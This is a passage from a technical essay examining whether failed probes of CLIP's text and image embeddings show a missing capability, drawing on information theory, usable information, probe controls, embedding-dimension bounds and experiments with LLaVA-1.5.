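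One would expect this if the image embeddings contain little information about which side an object is on, or if they contain it in a form that the cosine similarity with the text embedding doesn't pick up. A text-only probe can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses no images. It can only rule out the explanation that the word is missing from the text embedding.

Adjectives are the more awkward case because the model usually matches them correctly even though the probe rarely recovers them. If recovery were necessary for matching, a matching score of A with a guessing rate of g would require a recovery rate of at least (A − g)/(1 − g). Even with a generous g of 0.25, an image score of 80% would require a recovery rate of at least 73%, and a text score of 87% would require at least 83%. The probe recovered 17%. A lower, more realistic guessing rate for the image score would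 widen the gap.

So exact recovery on CompPrompts is not necessary for matching on ControlledImCaps. The discrepancy is too large to be due to chance. Someone who had seen just the text-only results would have ruled out a capability that RoBERTa-CLIP has.

Differences between the two test sets may explain part of this gap. The 17% comes from the CompPrompts captions, while the 80% and 87% come from the image pairs in ControlledImCaps, which have different captions. If the adjectives or nouns in CompPrompts are rarer, the probe could fail on them and still succeed on most of the ControlledImCaps captions. The pair-by-pair comparison for ViT-L/14 is better evidence for necessity than any comparison between the two sets, because it uses the same items for the probe and the model.

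### What should count as a failed reconstruction?

The other likely explanation is the strictness of exact match. Suppose the captions are "a black cat on a sofa" and "a white cat on a sofa", and the decoder writes "a black kitten on a couch" and "a white kitten on a couch". Both count as failures under exact match, but the decoder has recovered the colour, which is all that's needed to tell the two pictures apart. A model with these embeddings could easily get the pair right.

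There are at least three ways to define failure for such a pair:

- **Any word is wrong.** This is exact match. It makes the probe harder than the capability, because matching doesn't require the model to distinguish a sofa from a couch.
- **The word that differs between the captions is wrong.** Under this rule the invented pair passes. Someone has to decide what to do with near-synonyms, such as "dark" for "black".
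- **The decoder can't tell which caption is which.** Instead of generating text, the decoder gives a probability to each of the two captions. The pair passes if the first caption is more probable given its own embedding t₁, and the second is more probable given t₂.

The third rule is the closest to the matching task. If the two embeddings are identical, passing would require the first caption to be both more and less probable than the second, so the pair must fail, as it must on the matching test. The rule also ignores errors that affect both captions equally. Necessity is much more plausible under this rule than under exact match, though it still depends on whether the decoder can use the difference between the embeddings.

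With a more lenient definition, more models that can't do the matching will pass, so a pass becomes even weaker evidence. This is a reasonable trade for a probe meant to rule a capability out, because such a conclusion is only as reliable as the claim that capable models pass.

Training experiments also suggest that a recovery probe should not require exact wording. In *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 captioned images with an added loss that is small when a frozen T5 decoder can generate a caption from the text embedding. Average accuracy on five compositional benchmarks was 63.9% with this loss and 62.2% without it. Making captions easier to recover therefore seems to help matching, but only slightly.

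The encoder read one caption of an image, and the decoder had to generate a different caption of the same image. When Kwon and colleagues had the decoder generate the original caption instead, the embeddings of paraphrases moved apart as training went on, and the encoder got worse at recognising that two differently worded captions meant the same thing. They interpret this as overfitting to the exact wording.

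The weight of the reconstruction loss also mattered. With a second loss that keeps paraphrases together, average accuracy was 63.8% without the reconstruction loss, 64.1% with a small weight on it, and 61.8% with a weight 20 times larger. An embedding can hold only so much information, and some of the details a decoder needs to reproduce a sentence don't help to pick out a picture. An encoder could therefore improve its exact-match score while getting worse at matching sentences to pictures.

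The result also depends on what counts as failing the *matching* test. Under the rule that Zhu and colleagues propose, which compares the totals for the right and wrong combinations, a contrastive model passes if v₁·t₁ + v₂·t₂ > v₁·t₂ + v₂·t₁. This rearranges to

(v₁ − v₂)·(t₁ − t₂) > 0.

Only the differences between the images and between the captions remain. If one image scores higher with both captions, as often happens when the image score is zero, that advantage cancels out. Identical text embeddings still fail, because t₁ − t₂ is zero and so is the product.

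Under this rule SigLIP-B16, a contrastive model similar to CLIP, gets 67% on Winoground, compared with a group score of 10.25%. Chance is 50% here and 1/6 for the group score, so the improvement is smaller than it looks, but 67% still implies that the model solves about a third of the items without guessing. Some of the 297 pairs that ViT-L/14 failed despite two good reconstructions might become successes if scored this way. The rule assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images, which we can't assume when a search engine compares a single query with millions of pictures.

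### Caption types that are hard for both encoders

The pair-by-pair comparison combines different types of caption, so the result has another possible explanation. Some types may be hard for the text encoder and, independently, for the image encoder. Failed reconstructions and failed matches would then occur together even if the information lost in the text embedding did not affect matching.

This is quite plausible. Web captions seldom say that something is on the left, so contrastive training does little to make either encoder record it. Longer captions are also harder to compress, and they tend to describe pictures with more in them. On Winoground, Thrush and colleagues found that CLIP's text score was 35% for items with one main predicate, such as "water is in a bottle", and 19% for items with two, such as "left is blue and right is red". The captions alone don't show which encoder causes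 the drop.

This invented example has two types of caption, with 100 pairs of each. Each cell gives the number of pairs the model matches correctly out of the total in that category.

| Invented counts | Both captions rebuilt | At least one not rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 57 of 95 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Left and right | 0 of 55 (0%) | 0 of 45 (0%) |
| Both types together | 57 of 150 (38%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |

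Within each type of pair, reconstruction makes no difference. The model matches 60% of the colour pairs whether or not the probe rebuilds their captions, and it matches none of the left/right pairs. Across both types combined, however, the image score is zero for 94% of the pairs whose captions the probe fails to rebuild and for 62% of the others. These figures are close to the 96% and 59% that Kamath and colleagues found for ViT-L/14.

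The probe predicts which pairs ViT-L/14 will get wrong equally well under both explanations, as long as the mix of caption types stays the same. But the explanations have different implications for which encoder to improve. They also lead to different expectations for a new model that combines the old text encoder with a better image encoder. If the problem was on the image side, the new model might succeed on pairs that the probe had ruled out.

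The argument from identical vectors doesn't have this weakness. If two captions have the same embedding, no image encoder can help the model distinguish them. But a failed reconstruction doesn't establish that the embeddings are the same, and neither does the correlation with matching failures if the type of caption explains that correlation.

Not all types are hard for both encoders, either. In simple synthetic scenes, Koishigarina and colleagues could read which colour belongs to which object from CLIP's text embeddings and from its image embeddings, although CLIP performed close to chance when choosing between the right caption and one with the colours swapped.

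Comparing pairs within each type would help to separate the explanations. For example, one could check whether the model does worse on colour pairs when the probe fails. This comparison is informative only for types with a middling score and a fair number of failed reconstructions. RoBERTa-CLIP's image score on left/right captions is 1, so nearly all of those pairs fail whether or not the probe reconstructs the captions, and the comparison couldn't show a visible effect.

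Even a small sample could be enough to rule out the type of caption as the explanation. If the 97 estimated failures for ViT-L/14 were spread evenly over six types, each type would have about 16. Suppose the model matches 60% of the pairs of some type. If reconstruction made no difference, it should get about 10 of those 16 right, and the probability of its getting one or none right would be roughly 1 in 93,000.

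It wouldn't rule out difficulty that varies within a type. A colour caption about a rare animal might be hard to rebuild, and the animal might also be hard to recognise in a picture. Researchers could control for this by keeping the two pictures fixed and changing the wording of the captions, for instance by replacing the animal's rare name with a common one. Only some wordings would be recoverable, but the image embeddings would stay the same. If the model matched the pictures only with the recoverable wordings, the image encoder couldn't be the reason.

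## Whether a failed probe shows that information is missing

A failed probe rules out a capability only if the model cannot use information that the probe cannot extract. This is true when two captions have identical embeddings, but a decoder can also fail on captions whose embeddings differ, and the model might still be able to use the difference.

### The data processing inequality

The case for the assumption starts from a theorem of information theory. The *mutual information* I(X; Z) measures, in bits, how much knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about X. Suppose an encoder turns a caption X into an embedding Z, and a later step turns Z into an output Y without any other access to the caption. The *data processing inequality* then states that

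I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z).

The output of any step applied to the embedding, such as a T5 decoder, a linear classifier or CLIP's cosine similarity, cannot contain more information about the caption than the embedding does. If the embedding has lost the word order, no score that CLIP computes from it can depend on the word order.

We can't use the data processing inequality to infer from a decoder's poor output that the embedding lacks information. The inequality implies only that the embedding holds at least as much information about the caption as the output does. If a decoder writes the same sentence for every caption, then I(X; Y) = 0, however much information the embedding holds.

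In principle, embeddings lose almost no information. If an encoder gives every caption on a list a different vector, a lookup table could recover each caption perfectly. Identifying one of the 18,100 captions in CompPrompts takes log₂ 18,100, or about 14.1 bits. If CLIP ViT-B/32 gives each of them a different vector, its embedding holds all 14.1 bits, even though Kamath and colleagues' decoder rebuilt only 13.2% of the captions from it. An embedding of 512 16-bit numbers also has far more capacity than a caption requires. It has 8,192 bits, while a caption of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs at most about 312.

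Lo measured how far apart text encoders place captions that differ only in which object has which colour. Across the encoders of 18 models, the average distance ranged from 0.195 to 0.321, on a scale where identical vectors are 0 apart and opposite ones 2. These distances correspond to angles of about 11° to 18°, so the vectors are close together but not identical.

Contrastive training does not guarantee even this much. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for an idealised version of the training objective, some text encoders reach the optimum while giving a caption and a reordered version of it the same vector. It proves similar results for captions that differ by a replaced or added word. The vectors from such an encoder lack the information needed to tell the captions apart. The proof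 shows only that these encoders exist, though, and Lo's measurements suggest that training didn't produce one in any of the 18 models, at least for colours.

### Usable information

Mutual information is a poor guide to what a model can do, because it is nearly at its maximum for almost any encoder. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) proposes an alternative. One of its examples is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with an opponent's plans but doesn't help a reader who can't decrypt it.

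Their measure depends on who is reading. Choose a set V of predictors that the reader could use. Each predictor f takes either an embedding z or an empty input ∅, and gives a probability to every possible answer y. Then define

H_V(Y | Z) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[z](y) that any f in V achieves,

H_V(Y) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any f in V achieves,

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

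H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y that remains when the best predictor in V doesn't receive the embedding Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains when it does. The *usable information*, I_V, is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z). If V contains every possible function, I_V equals the mutual information between Y and Z.

Four captions are enough to show how far apart the two measures can be.

| Caption | Cube named first? | Red named first? | Colour of the cube |
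|---|---|---|---|
| red cube and blue sphere | yes | yes | red |
| blue sphere and red cube | no | no | red |
| blue cube and red sphere | yes | no | blue |
| red sphere and blue cube | no | yes | blue |

An encoder might keep only two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is 1 if the caption names the cube first and −1 otherwise, and b is 1 if it names red first and −1 otherwise. The cube is red exactly when a × b = 1, so the embedding determines the cube's colour, and the mutual information between the two is 1 bit.

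A linear probe, however, can only compute a weighted sum of a and b. The two captions with a red cube have the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so any weights that raise the sum for one lower it equally for the other. The same is true of the two captions with a blue cube. A linear probe therefore does best by giving each colour a probability of 1/2, which yields 0 bits of usable information. A probe that can multiply a by b can recover the full bit.

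*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information but little that is usable, and that how much is usable depends on the decoder as well as the representation.

Usable information also doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message increases the information that a reader can use, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, although it adds nothing to the mutual information. Similarly, a network layer that computes a × b can increase the information that a linear probe can use. A linear probe can therefore fail at one layer and succeed at a later one, so the earlier failure doesn't show that the network has lost the information.

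### When a failed probe does rule out a capability

The reader that matters for a rule-out is the model's own next step. Let D be the set of predictors that this step could implement, and V the set that the probe could implement. If V includes everything in D, the best predictor in V is at least as good as the best in D. As long as both sets also include every fixed guess, it follows that

I_V(Z → Y) ≥ I_D(Z → Y).

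If the probe can extract at least as much from the embedding as the model's next step could, and even the best predictor in V extracts nothing, then the next step can't extract anything either.

CLIP's next step is very simple. Given two images with embeddings v₁ and v₂, it assigns a caption t to the first image when

(v₁ − v₂)·t > 0.

This is a linear classifier of the caption's embedding. If no linear classifier can separate the captions of one image from those of the other, CLIP can't sort them correctly, however good its image encoder is. A CLIP-style model with the two-number encoder above can't match all four captions, although their embeddings determine the cube's colour, so the linear probe's failure is a sound reason to rule out the capability. The same failure would be very weak evidence against the capability if the embedding went into a multi-layer network, which could learn to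 multiply.

A T5 decoder is much more powerful than a linear classifier, but it may still not meet the condition. V contains every predictor that the decoder could become, and training produces only one of them. If the training data are too few or of the wrong kind, that predictor may extract much less information than the best one in V would. Kamath and colleagues trained their decoder on web captions, which seldom require it to distinguish "red cube and blue sphere" from "blue cube and red sphere". A linear classifier might therefore succeed on captions like these even though the decoder failed.

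### Controls

A *positive control* tests whether a probe can find information that the researchers know is there. For example, Kamath and colleagues recovered 92.9% of captions from the embeddings of a proof-of-concept encoder. A positive control is more convincing when its embeddings resemble the ones being tested, and this encoder's embeddings may be easier to decode than CLIP's.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) provide a closer match in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* They investigated whether a simple rule connects the colours and shapes in a two-object scene to CLIP's embedding of it. They trained small networks to predict the embedding from a list of the colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes whose colour-shape combinations were absent from training. Linear probes could usually read the individual colours and shapes from the predicted embeddings. For CLIP's image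 encoder, though, the probes never recovered the right colour together with the right shape for more than 20% of the objects.

A weak method could have caused this failure, so Uselis and colleagues varied it. They made the networks up to 64 times wider, trained them on 10% to 90% of the objects, and replaced them with two methods based on decision trees. The pattern stayed much the same. They also trained dual encoders from scratch that did recognise unseen combinations, and even small networks predicted those encoders' embeddings well. The method can therefore find a simple rule when a model has one, which makes its failure on CLIP more informative. Uselis and colleagues still caution that a rule is only simple or complex relative to the methods they tried.

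A positive control can also come from the same model. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about, then trained linear probes on the vision encoders of six models to distinguish blurred pictures from clean ones. The probes were right 72–79% of the time on pictures where the blur barely affected the model's output, and 86–91% of the time where it did affect the output (chance was 50%). The higher scores suggest that the probes did worse on the first group because the blur left a weaker trace in the encoder, and not simply because the probes were weak.

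Other controls guard against the opposite error, a probe that passes too easily. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks*, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels, for example by assigning each word an arbitrary category. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, it may have succeeded by memorising. Control tasks can also help interpret a failure. A probe that learns the random labels but not the real ones has enough capacity to memorise, so a lack of capacity is a less likely explanation for its failure.

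It also helps to compare a trained encoder with an untrained one. When Uselis and colleagues gave CLIP's encoders random weights, probes still identified objects with an accuracy of 0.60 from text and 0.71 from images, compared with 1.00 and 0.96 for the trained model. Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, and a probe can undo some of the scrambling. A score far above chance on a trained model therefore does not by itself show that the model learned anything relevant.

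More training data and stronger probes help show whether the probe caused the failure. If accuracy is still rising at the largest amount of data, the result shows a limit of the probe. If accuracy levels off long before that and stronger probes do no better, it is more likely that the information is missing.

### Reading colours from CLIP's embeddings

Koishigarina and colleagues used linear probes to find out why CLIP confuses captions that differ only in which object has which colour. They tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on pictures of two objects from three synthetic datasets. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, while PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE have rendered animals with unnatural colours or textures. They trained separate probes on the caption and image embeddings, and compared the probes' accuracy with CLIP's accuracy at choosing between the right caption and one with the colours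 swapped.

| Accuracy | Probe on text | Probe on images | CLIP's matching | Matching after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

CLIP's matching accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. For a probe with eight colours to choose from, Koishigarina and colleagues report a baseline of 12%, the accuracy of a blind guess. A probe on a bag-of-words representation would do better, because the representation shows which two colours are present and only their assignment to the objects is left to chance. Two objects in CLEVR have the same colour about one time in eight, so this probe would be right about 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56% of the time. The actual probes are far more accurate than both baselines.

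The image result on PUG:SPAR is weaker evidence than the others. The animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right always red or stone-textured, so a probe could predict the colour partly from the animal's position. Koishigarina and colleagues created PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut.

The probes also work on more crowded scenes. As the number of objects rose from two to ten, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for text but fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 for images. In another test, linear classifiers detected a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while CLIP itself, choosing between two captions, stayed at chance.

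As a negative control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to report which colours were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text, and they take the drop from CLIP's scores as confirmation that a bag of words lacks the structure needed for binding. But a true bag of words should score only about 0.56. The text encoder must have kept much of the binding information, presumably because its training neither required nor penalised it. The control shows that binding is easier to read from CLIP's embeddings than from this encoder's, but not how the probes perform when binding is absent.

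The linear map in the last column of the table is the strongest evidence that CLIP's embeddings contain what matching needs. It replaces CLIP's score v·t with

v·(At),

where A is a matrix of 768 × 768 numbers. Training starts with the identity matrix, which leaves the score unchanged, and adjusts A to favour the right captions over swapped ones. Both encoders stay frozen. The map helps even when the model has to find the right caption among all those in the dataset. On PUG:SPARE, its success rate rises from 6% to 90%. Because the same matrix applies to every caption, it can't add anything about a particular one. By the data processing inequality, whatever the new score picks up about a caption was already in t.

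The probe weights suggest why the original score didn't reflect this information. If both encoders recorded colours the same way, the image probes and the text probes would have similar weights. Their cosine similarity was only between 0.09 and 0.20 on the three datasets, and the map raised it to between 0.65 and 0.78. The two encoders apparently store the same facts along different directions, so CLIP's dot product mostly compares unrelated things.

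How far this extends depends on what the probes and the map were trained on. The appendix explains that the test set contains new *combinations* of colour-object pairs that appear in training. For example, "brown cube and blue sphere" may be in the training set and "brown cube and red cylinder" in the test set. The main text says that each pair belongs to only one of the training, validation and test sets, but this can't be literally true, since a cube probe trained without red cubes couldn't learn to answer "red". Koishigarina and colleagues also tried a dataset from an earlier study that leaves some pairs, such as brown cubes, out of training altogether. The linear map scored 1.29% on that dataset, and 94.3% after they reshuffled it so that every pair appeared in training.

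Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation. CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for each coloured object, and for text these sums account for about 90% of the variance. The vector for "red cube" is more than a "red" part plus a "cube" part. When they subtracted the colour and shape parts from the text embeddings, probes still identified 99% of the objects, but when they subtracted the object vectors, accuracy fell to 4%. A probe or a linear map can learn the vector of each coloured object in its training data. But if no simple rule connects these vectors to colours and shapes, training on red cubes and brown spheres won't enable it to identify a brown cube.

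The gains are smaller on photographs. A linear map trained on ordinary captioned photographs raised CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy from 62% to 74% on the swapped-word items in SugarCrepe, a benchmark of near-miss captions, but lowered its accuracy at naming the object in an ImageNet picture from 56% to 46%. Accuracy on spatial relations in the What'sUp benchmark stayed at 31%. A map trained on spatial captions raised it to 54%, so CLIP's embeddings also contain at least some of the information needed for spatial matching.

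### Why the linear probe and the recovery probe disagree

Kamath and colleagues' decoder did badly on captions about which attribute belongs to which object. Linear probes on the same text encoder, from CLIP ViT-B/32, were about 99% accurate on all three of Koishigarina and colleagues' datasets. The two results are compatible because the probes have very different tasks.

| | Recovery probe | Linear probe |
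|---|---|---|
| Task | Write out the whole caption | Choose one of four or eight attributes for a given object |
| Training data | About three million captions from the web | Synthetic captions with the same wording pattern as the test |
| Counts as correct | Every word is right | The attribute is right |

Exact match is a much stricter measure. If a decoder gets each word of a ten-word caption right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it rebuilds the whole caption only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time, although it gets the colour right 90% of the time. The linear probe also has an easier task because it covers only one kind of object and a few possible answers. It was also trained on captions just like those in the test, whereas the decoder was trained on web data and the test captions are in an unfamiliar style. Training the T5 decoder on the synthetic captions would show how much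 of the difference comes from the training data.

If the recovery probe reproduces both captions of a pair, their embeddings must differ, but a failure shows only that this decoder, with this training, couldn't reproduce both captions.

The linear probe's success shows that the embeddings of these captions are linearly distinguishable, at least for pairs the probe was trained on. It doesn't show that CLIP uses the difference when matching captions to images, and the matching scores show that it mostly doesn't. A linear probe's failure despite plenty of training on similar captions would have been better evidence against CLIP than the decoder's failure, because CLIP's matching is also linear.

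### Limits on what any encoder can do

Some researchers have tried to prove that no arrangement of vectors could support a capability. Such a proof would rule out the capability for every encoder of the relevant type, without the need for a probe.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, study search engines that give each document and each query a single vector and return the k documents with the highest dot products. They ask how many dimensions the vectors need if every possible set of k documents is to be the right answer to some query. Suppose there are n documents, all vectors have length 1, and the right documents must outscore the others by at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

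C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof starts with two queries that have different answers. Some document i belongs only to the first answer, and some document j only to the second. The first query must score i above j by 2γ, and the second must score j above i by 2γ, which is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives the bound.

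With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. A model with 512 dimensions therefore can't return every set of 1,000 with that margin, regardless of training. For matching an image to a single caption (k = 1) among a million, the bound is only 6 dimensions, so it doesn't explain CLIP's failures.

Real systems may need many more dimensions than this minimum. To estimate how many, Weller and colleagues dropped the encoder and used gradient descent to adjust the document and query vectors directly on the test items. They added documents until the method could no longer get every pair right. For 100 documents it needed more than 18 dimensions, although the bound requires only 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 512 dimensions are enough for all pairs among about 500,000 documents, and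 4,096 for about 250 million.

They argue that no real model can succeed where these free vectors fail. But gradient descent can miss a solution, just as a trained decoder can. Lo cites a published result that implies that four dimensions are enough for every pair among *any* number of documents, if the margin can be as small as necessary. To see how, give each document an angle θ on a circle and the vector

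x(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) / √2.

For two documents at angles s and t, the product (1 − cos(θ − s))(1 − cos(θ − t)) is zero at s and t and positive everywhere else. Expanding it gives a constant minus a weighted sum of the four coordinates of x(θ). A query vector with those weights therefore scores the two documents equally and every other document lower. Yet Weller and colleagues' fitted curve gives a limit of about seven documents for four dimensions.

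This arrangement would be useless in practice because, with 100 evenly spaced documents, the smallest difference in scores is about one millionth, which rounding could erase. So the free-vector experiment is good evidence about what developers can achieve with ordinary training, but only the bound with a margin is a strict limit.

Real models also fail where geometry is no obstacle. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset with documents that list what a person likes and queries such as "Who likes apples?" Its small version has 46 documents and 1,000 queries, each with two right answers. Free vectors solve it in 12 dimensions. The embedding models they tested, with up to 4,096 dimensions, found fewer than 60% of the right documents in their top two results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given all the documents in its prompt. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*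 (2026) reports that other researchers have since traced the difficulty of LIMIT mainly to causes other than geometry, including failures of learning. It also finds that on realistic benchmarks, search models often perform far below what the geometry of their document vectors allows.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a stronger claim about CLIP. They argue that no space of its kind can represent basic image content and also handle attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. Their argument about binding has three steps:

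1. A picture of a car and a ball should match "car" and "ball" better than it matches the name of any absent object. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that does this best. Assuming that the vectors of all objects add up to roughly zero, it is the sum of the car and ball vectors, scaled to length 1.
2. Making an object red changes its vector by adding a multiple of the vector for "red". The multiple is the same for any two objects that are equally associated with red.
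3. A red car with a black ball is therefore car + ball + red + black, with some weights. A black car with a red ball is the same sum with the same weights, so the two pictures have identical embeddings.

The first step is stricter than matching requires. The present objects only need to score higher than the absent ones, so vectors other than the best one may also work. The second step ignores anything specific to red cars that isn't shared with red things or cars in general. Kang and colleagues allow for random noise, but a part of the vector that depends systematically on the pair isn't noise, and it would make the two sums different. The object vectors that Uselis and colleagues found in CLIP have such a part.

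Lo proves that the conditions for recognising objects and binding attributes, as he formulates them, can hold together. Twice as many dimensions as there are objects in a scene can be enough. Any proof that these conditions can't hold together must therefore rely on an additional assumption. Lo's formulation doesn't cover spatial relations or negation, so it doesn't settle those parts of Kang and colleagues' argument.

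Experiments are also evidence against the claim about binding. Kang and colleagues conclude that neither retraining CLIP nor reprojecting its embeddings can fix the problem, but Koishigarina and colleagues raised matching to about 95% on synthetic scenes with a linear map, which is a reprojection. Uselis and colleagues trained dual encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with 125,000 possible objects. Once the training data included 40% of the objects, the models recognised the rest almost perfectly.

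Kang and colleagues' remedy is to compare every word of the caption with every patch of the image and have a small network score the resulting grid. This raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7% on What'sUp and from 20.2% to 39.9% on a test of colour binding in CLEVR. Guessing gives 25% on both. The gains show that CLIP's separate word and patch vectors contain useful information, but they are not evidence that a single vector couldn't hold it.

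Lo does derive a limit for one particular way of building embeddings, in which the vector for a phrase combines the vectors of its b parts, and each part may itself be a phrase. Every level of nesting divides the effect of a change by b. When two words trade places at depth D, the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings falls by

2 / b^D.

With two parts per phrase, the change from a swap is 1 at the first level of nesting, 0.5 at the second and 0.25 at the third. In Lo's simulations, a change has to exceed about 10/√N to stand out from the noise in N dimensions. This threshold is 0.44 for the smaller CLIP models, which have 512 dimensions, so a swap is detectable at two levels of nesting but not at three. The limit applies only to encoders that combine phrases in this way, and an encoder that memorised its captions could avoid it.

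## Whether the capability depends on what was probed

Even when a representation lacks some information, the model might still have the capability. Ruling it out requires two more premises. First, the representation must be a *bottleneck*, meaning that all the information the task needs passes through it. Otherwise the missing information may reach the model's output by a *bypass*, a route that avoids the probed representation. Second, the task must require the missing information, because otherwise the model could find the right answers without it.

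CLIP scores an image against a caption using only their pooled embeddings, so these embeddings are a bottleneck by design. But developers also build CLIP's image encoder into larger models, where the premise that a capability depends on the pooled embeddings needs checking.

### Pictures that CLIP embeds almost identically

In 2023, even the best generative vision-language models made simple mistakes, such as misjudging which way a dog was facing. Most open-source models of this kind used CLIP's image encoder, and *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) suggested that the encoder was the cause.

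They looked for pairs of pictures that differ visibly but have almost the same CLIP embedding. Searching for similar CLIP embeddings alone would mostly turn up near-duplicates, so they also compared the pictures using DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions and tends to keep more visual detail. They searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them *CLIP-blind pairs*.

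Tong and colleagues picked 150 pairs of pictures and wrote questions about a detail that differed within each pair, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" In the resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), a model gets a pair right only if it answers correctly for both pictures. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. The only models that got more than 25% of the pairs right were GPT-4V and Gemini.

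The questions fell into nine types, such as orientation and counting, and CLIP and the generative models tended to struggle with the same ones. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP's encoder, both had scores that correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7. Tong and colleagues concluded that such encoders "could become a bottleneck".

A correlation across nine types is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for a coefficient of 0.7 runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. Counting might also be hard for CLIP and for a language model for different reasons.

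More seriously, the search compared pooled embeddings, which LLaVA-1.5 never receives. Its language model gets the 576 patch tokens, and these can differ between two pictures whose pooled embeddings are nearly the same.

Two pictures can be distinguishable even when their embeddings have a high cosine similarity. *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024), the first version of their comparison of CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, gives the example of the vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10). Their cosine similarity is 0.989, but subtracting the third number from the first gives −2 for one and 2 for the other. Even CLIP's own score could separate a typical CLIP-blind pair. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 0.32 apart, so a caption's scores for the two pictures can differ by as much as 0.32 if its embedding points in the direction of the difference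 between theirs. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* similarly warns that the distribution of cosine similarities is not a reliable sign of poorly aligned image embeddings.

Some of Tong and colleagues' results also suggest that the encoder was not the main limit. Giving the language model DINOv2's features alongside CLIP's raised the MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7% for the original LLaVA, but only from 24.7% to 28.0% for LLaVA-1.5. Switching from the original LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 at the same image resolution raised the score more, from 6.0% to 24.7%. LLaVA-1.5 has a newer language model and more training data, but it still relies on CLIP for vision.

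### The same encoder inside LLaVA-1.5

Li and colleagues tested the bottleneck premise more directly, using pairs of What'sUp photographs that differ only in the position of an object. One picture might show a dog to the left of a table and the other the same dog to the right of it. The two CLIP embeddings have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, which is even closer than MMVP's threshold requires. The model has to choose the right caption for both pictures. Every system in the table uses the same frozen CLIP image encoder.

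| System | Left/right pairs correct |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on LLaVA-1.5's training data | 2.0% |
| The same, with a stronger text encoder | 1.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 98.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with all patch tokens | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with only the summary vector | 8.7% |

CLIP's 1.9% is about what luck would produce, since the two image embeddings are only about 8° apart and 8°/360° is roughly 2%.

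LLaVA-1.5's success shows that the encoder's output distinguishes left from right. By the data processing inequality, nothing after the encoder can restore a difference that the encoder erased.

The last two rows show how the information reaches the language model. Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that its language model received only the encoder's summary vector, called the [CLS] vector, and it scored 8.7%. A model retrained the same way with all the patch tokens scored 68.9%, which is the fair comparison because the retraining itself lowered the score. Most of the ability therefore depended on the patch tokens, which bypass the summary vector. But the 8.7% score is also a failed probe, so it doesn't prove that the summary vector lacks the information. A linear map trained on spatial captions can extract some of it from CLIP's pooled embeddings.

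Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data, which includes about 13,000 examples that mention left or right, hardly changed CLIP's score, so the data alone doesn't seem to explain LLaVA-1.5's advantage. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with one based on Llama 2, a much larger language model, also made little difference. When Li and colleagues also added wrong captions with "left" and "right" swapped, CLIP scored 1.0% with its original text encoder and 2.9% with the stronger one. They did not train any CLIP model from scratch or use larger batches, so these results don't rule out that some other contrastive training could work.

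CLIP's failure on these pairs shows that it lacks the capability when its pooled vectors are compared by cosine similarity, but other models that use its encoder could still have it.

A single vector can sometimes hold enough detail, too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to produce one vector for a picture and compared it with caption vectors by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. Unlike CLIP, this model could process a question before producing the picture's vector. It got 30.0% of the MMVP pairs right with the question and 9.3% without it, while CLIP got 14.0%. Having the question lets the model put the relevant detail into the vector.

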